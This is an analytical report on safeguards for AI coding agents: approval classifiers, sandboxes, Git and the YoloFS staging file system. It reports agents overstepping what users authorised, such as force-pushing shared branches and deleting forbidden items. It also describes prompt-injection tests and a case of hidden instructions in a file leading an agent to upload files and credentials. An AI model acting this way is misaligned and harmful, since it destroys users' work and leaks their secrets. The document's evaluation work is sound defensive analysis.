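| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, of 52 | Invented data leaks missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 850 (8.5%) | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Both stages | 40 (0.4%) | 9 (17%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, and the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic generated the 1,000 attempts to leak data. The first column gives the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and the other two give the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. (6.6% of 52 is 3.4, which isn't a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged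 several runs.)

The slower review therefore releases 810 harmless calls and five or six of the 52 dangerous actions. It can only release calls the filter has stopped, so adding it cannot reduce the number of dangerous actions that get through.

Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate the miss rate for dangerous actions precisely. With nine misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The estimated error rate on harmless calls is much more precise, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, though calls from the same session resemble each other and so provide less information than 10,000 unrelated calls would.

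The interval does not account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases. The set includes only overeager actions that someone noticed. Anthropic also used these 52 cases while adjusting the fast filter and comparing designs, which tends to make results on them better than results on new cases. All the sessions came from Anthropic's own employees, who may phrase their requests unusually well.

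### Is the trade worth making?

Weighing the two rates against each other requires knowing how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, or ten in 10,000. The filter alone would stop about nine of those ten and block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about eight and block 40 harmless actions. The second stage thus lets one more dangerous action through but prevents about 810 needless blocks.

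Besides annoying people, those 810 blocks would bring back approval prompts, which Claude Code returns to when a session reaches auto mode's limit of 20 blocks. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, that would happen after about 235 harmless calls, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. A stricter classifier would therefore soon return many decisions to the user, whose limited attention was the original reason for using a classifier.

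Sending everything that the filter flags straight to the user would have the same drawback. The user would get about 860 prompts in 10,000 actions, nine of them for dangerous actions. A user who refused 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as the 1,053 testers did, would stop about one of the nine, while the slower review stops about eight. A very attentive user could stop more, but would have to read 850 prompts for harmless actions.

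Even with both stages, most blocks are mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one block in six is justified, and if one in 100,000 is dangerous, the share falls to about one in 480. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial by the classifier, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a denial even if every session consisted of 26 harmless calls.

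OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that Codex users had approved themselves. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is much weaker evidence of safety, because users approve nearly everything, including some actions they shouldn't. Auto-review missed 9.7% of invented overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's auto mode. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, so the different cases may explain the gap.

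### Danger recognised, consent assumed

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or done as permission.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to "clean up the PR" and later approves a force-push to her own branch. An hour later, the agent tries to force-push to a branch she shares with a colleague. The classifier identifies the risk of overwriting the colleague's work and checks whether Ana authorised the push. Her request and her earlier approval both resemble authorisation, but neither covers the shared branch. Ana didn't mention overwriting anything in her request, and she gave the approval for a branch on which only her own work was at risk.

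People make this mistake too, and the rules about explicit requests exist to prevent it. Anthropic says that it tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A classifier that demanded an exact description of every action would block much of what users want, since they use an agent partly to avoid giving such descriptions. Anthropic also tested a version that judged the agent's actions without considering the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of all the versions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

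A model that was better at spotting dangerous commands would therefore still miss many of these cases. Users can help by stating the target and the limit. An instruction such as "clean up the PR, but don't rewrite history on any shared branch" leaves much less to infer.

### Deliberate attacks

Unlike an overeager agent, an attacker who plants instructions might be trying to get past the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

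The combined figure slightly overstates the classifier's performance because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. For unseen attacks, Anthropic reports that the classifier now caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If 12 in every 100 unseen attacks had got through at first, about six of those would still succeed, along with about two of the other 88. The total is nearly 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks there were, or whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless actions, which matters because a classifier can always catch more attacks by blocking more of everything.

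Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review, carried out the attacker's instructions in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%).

If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But there were ten attempts at each of the 72 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%.

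The more important comparison is with the same models in bypass mode, where nothing was checking them. There, the attack success rate for Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in 2,160 with auto mode. If auto mode had made no difference, both successes would still have occurred in bypass mode about a quarter of the time. The test is good evidence that Claude models resist these attacks but hardly any about auto mode's effect, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own and left very few for the classifier to block.

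Auto-review could show a larger effect because more attempts succeeded without it. In Codex's Full Access mode, which runs without auto-review, 137 of 720 attempts succeeded, compared with 42 with auto-review. The sandbox may account for some of this reduction, since Full Access removes that too.

The comparison between the two companies' products is less informative because Trajectory Labs gave both the same browser tools and left out the protections built into each company's own browser extension. Many of the tasks involved web pages rather than shell commands, and Codex did worse on the browser tasks. The test also used a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced. Willison had these results in mind when he asked for more independent confirmation.

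In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 99.3% of invented attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues also included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. That may be right, but deletions matter most to someone worried about their files. Researchers have also got harmful actions past such checks since these products appeared, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

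### Flagged sessions in real use

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, mentioned earlier, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those under manual approval. The model that graded the sessions rated the severity of the harm from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

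Nobody assigned the sessions to a mode at random, and the percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, ten in every 10,000 sessions might contain such harm in both modes. If the safety systems flagged those ten in each mode, plus 149 harmless sessions under manual approval and 407 under auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic reports, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if auto mode sessions were longer and so gave the safety systems more to flag by mistake. Ruling it out would require the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

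The definition of unrequested harm may also make manual approval look worse than it is. A user who knowingly accepts an approval prompt for a risky action has authorised that action, even if they never asked for it. Anthropic doesn't explain how its grading model treated such cases. If the grades depended only on the original request, the 6.3% includes some actions that users understood and wanted.

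### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They tested auto mode in April 2026 with 128 requests they wrote about four routine jobs: deleting old Git branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could cover and how much depended on the system involved. One request was "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", and a vaguer one was "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

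For every request, a fixed list specified which items the agent could change and which it had to leave alone. Allowed and forbidden items had similar names, and some of the forbidden ones belonged to other people, much like Ana's `shop-train-v2` and her colleague's `shop-train-2`. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in containers with simulated tools. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected a forbidden item. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 actions (81%).

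Anthropic's 17% and this 81% are shares of different things:

| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own cases, both stages | 9 of 52 (17%) | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Auto mode allows some kinds of action without consulting the classifier. These made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of the 93 were unsafe. The 81% miss rate includes all 51, so it reflects what a user of auto mode would have experienced. The 70% rate measures the classifier's own decisions, which makes it the fairer comparison with Anthropic's 17%.

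Most of the large remaining gap probably comes from the choice of test cases. Anthropic used 52 actions that a person had recognised as going too far. Ji and colleagues built their cases to lie close to the limit of what the user had authorised, and they counted any change to a forbidden item as unsafe, however small the damage. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intention was ambiguous. Ji and colleagues deliberately tested that weakness, and they attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the workload, not to a fault in Anthropic's measurement.

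The unsafe actions were also spread unevenly across the four jobs. Removing stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions and 78 of the 115 misses. Without that job, auto mode missed 37 of the remaining 58 unsafe actions, or 64%. The lowest miss rate was 53%, for cancelling jobs on the cluster. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of jobs, but the classifier did badly at all four.

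The labels are a smaller source of doubt. Claude Opus assigned them by judging each action against the list, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues show that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But the same rate of disagreement across all 253 labels would affect about 30 of them.

Here too, catching more unsafe actions meant blocking more permitted ones. When the request concerned a live or shared system instead of a low-impact one, the classifier missed 75% of unsafe actions, down from 88%, but blocked 35% of permitted ones, up from 9%. It was more cautious about all actions and only modestly better at telling the two kinds apart.

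Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests in bypass mode. The agent completed the task without touching anything forbidden in 38 of 128 cases, compared with 42 in auto mode. Auto mode had five more successes at restarting services and one fewer at removing stored files. The overall difference could easily be chance, since each request ran only once in each mode.

These results cover one agent model and the classifier as it was in April 2026. Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6 for the classifier when it launched auto mode and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so a repeat test could give different results. Ji and colleagues also didn't ask people to approve the same actions. A user who remembered that their job's name ended in `-a`, and who read the name in the command to its last letter, might have refused to cancel the job ending in `-s`, which a classifier could easily take for the same person's work.

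## Limiting and undoing what a command does

Users, stored rules and approval classifiers all let some harmful commands through. The harm these commands do depends on how far their effects reach and whether the user can reverse them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, which it calls the "blast radius". According to Anthropic, better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain more access.

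### Likelihood, reach and reversibility

A command can be risky in one respect and harmless in another:

| Action | Likely to go wrong? | Reach | Can Ana reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a function in a committed file | Often | One file | Yes, with one Git command |
| Deleting the only copy of a photo she named exactly | Rarely | One file | No |
| Upgrading every program on the computer | Rarely | The whole machine | Partly, with effort |
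| Renaming 4,000 photos by a pattern | Often | 4,000 files | Yes, if the tool saved the old names |

The rewritten function and the photo have the same reach, but if an agent gets the function wrong ten times, Ana loses only some time. A check by a person or a model before the command runs can only make harm less likely. Reducing the command's reach or making its effect reversible helps even when every check has failed.

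### What a sandbox limits

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files, network connections and programs a command can reach. It checks each attempt to open or delete a file, so the same limits apply to `rm`, `find -delete` and a Python script.

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can't connect to an internet domain until someone has approved it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both limits. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send the user's SSH key to a stranger. If file access were unrestricted instead, the agent could escape the sandbox and so gain network access, for example by changing a startup file that the user's own shell runs later.

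Suppose Ana's agent runs two of her four commands in this sandbox, with her project as the working folder. `find ~ -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` deletes the project's two old logs and fails with an error on the other old logs in her home folder, so she happens to get the result she wanted. `find . -delete -name '*.log' -mtime +30` still empties the project, because the sandbox allows deletions there.

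A sandbox confined to a project would also have stopped the test script that deleted Guillemot's home folder. It might have stopped the deletion through 614 junctions, if the live project lay outside the writable folders and the sandbox checked where each junction led. But the developer in that case was on Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux.

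Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, not its own file tools or the programs that connect it to other services. To confine those too, the user can run all of Claude Code in a container or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen. Anthropic's reason is that office workers shouldn't have to judge a command like `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` at an approval prompt.

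### Which agents use one, and how many prompts it removes

According to Zhong and colleagues' comparison, Codex CLI and Cursor turn on a shell sandbox by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code offer one that the user has to turn on, and OpenCode has none. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 still describes Claude Code's sandbox as off by default. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, with no network access.

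Two companies have published figures for how much a sandbox reduces interruptions. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's agents stop 40% less often with a sandbox than without one. The figures measure different things, because an agent may stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. Neither company reports how many sessions it counted or whether sandboxed sessions did less harm.

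An 84% reduction would leave 16 prompts in a session that would otherwise have 100. That should reduce approval fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands even early in a session. Most of the sandbox's benefit therefore has to come from the limits it puts on commands, not from users reading the remaining prompts more carefully.

### When the boundary blocks ordinary work

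Many ordinary commands need access that isn't obvious from their names. A build, for example, may download packages or write to a cache in the user's home folder. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to the graphics processor. Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" in March 2026, because users have to configure each new capability.

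In Cursor's early tests, agents often retried a blocked command unchanged without asking for more access. Cursor then changed the error message to name the restriction responsible and sometimes to recommend requesting more access, and the agents recovered much better. This means the suggestion to leave the sandbox sometimes comes from the harness.

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code can all offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The user then has to respond again to an approval prompt that shows the command's text, under more pressure because the task has already failed once. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off.

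Claude Code doesn't always need the user's approval to rerun a command outside the sandbox. In auto mode, the approval classifier decides, and in bypass mode, the command reruns without a prompt. An allow rule also covers the rerun, so a user who once allowed `curl *` may believe the sandbox still limits `curl` when the agent can rerun it with full access. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Users can turn off both the reruns and this fallback, but only if they know the settings exist.

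### What remains exposed inside

A sandbox has to give the agent access to the files it works on. Claude Cowork can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion, which would protect photos in the folder from `rm`. Going by its description, though, the mode wouldn't stop an agent from overwriting a photo.

A file written inside the boundary can also do harm outside it later. Git hooks are scripts in a project's `.git` folder that Git runs automatically, for instance when the user commits, so Cursor's sandbox blocks writes to them. No sandbox can block writes to every file, because an agent's job is to write code. If the agent writes a harmful test script in Ana's project and she runs the tests from her own terminal, the script runs with all her permissions.

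Limits on reading are often looser than limits on writing. As of June 2026, sandboxed commands in Claude Code could by default read nearly every file on the computer, including SSH keys and the file where Amazon's tools store passwords, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Unless the user blocked access to those files, only the network limit kept a command from sending them to another computer.

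An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why that limit matters. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a normal request to run some instructions in Claude Code. One of the setup steps was to read the file with Amazon credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. An approval classifier that judges a command by the user's request is little help here, because the instruction came from the user, but a rule that blocks the address works regardless of what the user typed.

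Data can leak even through an approved address. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network rules allowed them. An outside researcher placed a file in the shared folder containing hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network check allowed the upload because the destination was permitted. Anthropic now rejects requests that carry any key other than the session's own. It concluded that approving a domain allows everything that someone can do through it. If a user approves `github.com` so that an agent can download code, the agent may also be able to publish files there.

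### What Git can restore

If a command damages files inside the boundary, the user needs a way to recover them. Programmers usually use Git for this. Once Ana has committed `notes.txt`, she can restore that version with `git restore notes.txt`, as long as the stored history is intact.

Git doesn't hold changes Ana hasn't committed, files outside the repository, or files she told it to ignore. Projects commonly ignore logs, large data files and `.env`, so Git couldn't restore a log that an agent deleted or passwords that it overwrote in `.env`. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, inside the project. `find` doesn't skip hidden folders, so Ana's faulty command would delete the history together with the files it could have restored. Zed's sandbox prevents this by blocking writes to `.git`, though `git commit` also has to write there. A copy on a server would survive the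 local deletion, but an agent that can push to the server may be able to damage that copy too.

In auto mode, Claude Code's agent can edit project files with its built-in tools without going through the approval classifier. Anthropic's reason is that users can review these edits through version control. This reason is weak for `.env` files and projects without Git, though it is a good one for committed source code.

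Claude Code also has its own undo feature, which saves a checkpoint before each of the user's messages. The `/rewind` command returns files to an earlier checkpoint. But Anthropic tells users not to treat this as a replacement for Git, because it tracks only changes made with the built-in file tools. If the agent removes `notes.txt` with `rm`, rewinding normally won't bring it back. Checkpoints also miss most edits by subagents, which are agents that the main one starts. The undo therefore works best for edits that the harness could already check by path, and hardly at all for shell commands.

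### Snapshots and staging

Some file systems can keep earlier versions of files no matter which program changes them. ZFS and Btrfs can take a snapshot, a record of how the files stood at one moment. But these file systems store data in their own formats, so Ana would first have to move her files to a new disk layout. Restoring a whole snapshot can also discard her own work unrelated to the agent.

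Staging avoids that by keeping the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Linux's OverlayFS can do this by placing a writable layer over the originals, but a single layer combines the changes from all commands. To undo one command separately, a tool has to add a new layer after each command. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, this approach slowed down as layers accumulated and failed at about 50 layers.

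YoloFS is a file system for Linux that combines staging with a snapshot after every command. Its name comes from "YOLO mode", a nickname for bypass mode. If the agent deletes `notes.txt`, YoloFS records the file as absent from the agent's view but leaves the real file alone, so the agent's next command behaves as if the file were gone. If the agent edits the file instead, YoloFS makes a copy and directs the agent's later reads and writes to the copy.

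YoloFS also logs each change and marks the log after every command. It returns to an earlier point by rebuilding the agent's view from the relevant entries. It keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go back to them if the reversal was a mistake, and the user can see what happened. In a test that built the Linux kernel repeatedly, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system except for 3.5 extra seconds to copy more than 100,000 accepted files into place.

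### A build with a malicious dependency

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with their `cargo build` example, in which a package's script tries to steal the user's SSH key:

1. The agent runs the build without an approval prompt for the command.
2. The script tries to read the key. By default, YoloFS asks the user before a command gets access to the home folder, so it pauses the script and shows the user the file's path and the kind of access.
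3. The user refuses, and the script never gets the key. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
4. The build continues, and YoloFS stages every change it makes to files.
5. When the build ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent the refused access and the list of changes.
6. The agent identifies the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries again with a different package.
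7. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either accepts them, discards them or leaves them staged for later.

The agent can't accept its own changes or answer the question about the key, because YoloFS takes those decisions only from the user.

The question in step 2 is much easier to answer than "May I run `cargo build`?", since a build has no obvious need for an SSH key. Real builds would probably also raise less obvious questions. `cargo` normally keeps downloaded packages in a subfolder of the home folder, so the user would have to allow that subfolder. YoloFS can store the answer as a rule for one path that applies to every command. An impatient user who allowed the whole home folder would also give the script access to the key.

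### How YoloFS did in tests

To test the system, Zhong and colleagues gave 11 routine-looking jobs to Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, without telling it to look for damage. Each job, such as checking code for errors or cleaning up after a build, involved a command that also did hidden damage. The harmful code was in a readable script in some projects, and behind a chain of scripts or in a compiled program in others.

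Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 jobs and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of those eight, a compiled program that was supposed to check code had deleted two files. Claude noted that this was unusual for such a tool and restored the earlier snapshot.

In the other three jobs, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script had copied the source code and then deleted the original, and Claude took this for normal deployment. An installer had overwritten the settings and `.env`, and Claude called the new contents "safe and expected". The third program had reset two configuration files. Claude failed when the damage looked like part of the job, much as approval classifiers fail when something the user said looks like permission. The deployment script was readable, so hidden code wasn't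 the main difficulty.

YoloFS held back the changes in all 11 jobs, so the real files would stay safe until someone accepted the changes. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how many would have rejected the three remaining sets of changes. Eleven jobs are also too few to estimate the self-correction rate precisely. If they were a random sample of such jobs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 94%. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes two missing files easy to notice, and a build that changes thousands of files would be a harder test.

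Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

The gap between 99% and 98% is about one task, so YoloFS made no real difference to Claude Code's success rate. It reduced requests for confirmation mainly inside the project, from 0.8 per task with Claude Code alone to none. Codex with its ordinary sandbox made just as few requests. YoloFS's advantages over Codex are therefore that it asks the user about files instead of commands and that it allows changes to be undone.

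The count includes only interactions that the agent needed to continue, so it appears to leave out the final review. If the user reviewed each of these tiny tasks separately, YoloFS would need about 1.4 interactions per task, more than Claude Code alone, although in a real session one review could cover fifty commands.

### Accepting changes instead of commands

With staging, the harness can run a command without asking first, then ask the user whether to accept the changes. For Ana's faulty command, the approval prompt would show a line of options in the wrong order, while the review would show that `notes.txt` was gone. A dry run can give similar information in advance, but it may differ from the real run, whereas the review lists what the command did.

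The review also lets users rely on what they already know. Ana may overlook the misplaced `-delete` in a command, but she knows whether she wants to keep her notes. In the three jobs where Claude accepted the damage, the project's owner would know better than the agent whether the source folder should still exist. The list could also have helped in a case like the junctions, because a file system records changes at their real location. The deletions should therefore appear under the live project, not under the mirror.

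It is unclear whether people would read the review carefully. A build can create thousands of files, and a user in a hurry may accept them all with one keystroke. Grouping the files by folder would shorten the list but could hide a harmful change. Staging also does little for errors that a list of files can't reveal, such as a wrong formula in a file the agent was supposed to edit.

### Effects that staging cannot hold back

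Staging works because a local file can exist in two versions while the user decides which to keep. But discarding changes can't undo sending a password to a stranger, so YoloFS prompts the user before a command reads a sensitive file. By default, though, it doesn't prompt for files inside the project, where `.env` usually is, and it doesn't control the network. A malicious build script could read `.env` and upload it without changing any files, so the final review would have nothing to list. Ana could deny access to `.env`, but her own program may need the passwords in it to run, in which case she would also need network limits.

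A sent message is similar, since the recipient may read it before the sender notices the mistake. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to share a script by publishing it on GitHub. The user could delete the page afterwards but couldn't know who had copied it.

Deletions on a remote service leave no local change to hold back, so only the service can make them reversible, as Railway did after the PocketOS loss. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could adopt YoloFS's principles of showing what an agent changed, making the changes reversible, and asking before making any that can't be reversed.

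Undoing only the local part of a task can create a new problem. Suppose an agent writes a script that changes the structure of a live database, runs it, and updates Ana's program to match. If she then discards the staged changes, her program returns to its old version but the database keeps its new structure, and the two no longer work together.

For remote services, the most dependable limit is on the credentials an agent can use. In Claude Code's web version, the agent works without the user's real GitHub credentials. A separate program holds them, checks that a push goes only to the branch set for that session, and then adds the credentials to the request. With this setup, an agent that misunderstood "clean up old branches" couldn't delete a colleague's branch, even if nobody had read the command. Similarly, an agent that only needs to look up records can use an account that can't change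 them.

Some tasks require the agent to send, publish or delete something remotely, and the user then has to decide beforehand whether to allow it. A sandbox usually prompts the user to allow or block a connection to a domain. This is a poor basis for the decision, because the same domain can be used to read a booking or to delete the whole database. The prompt would have to state what the request does, which item it affects and whether the service can restore that item.
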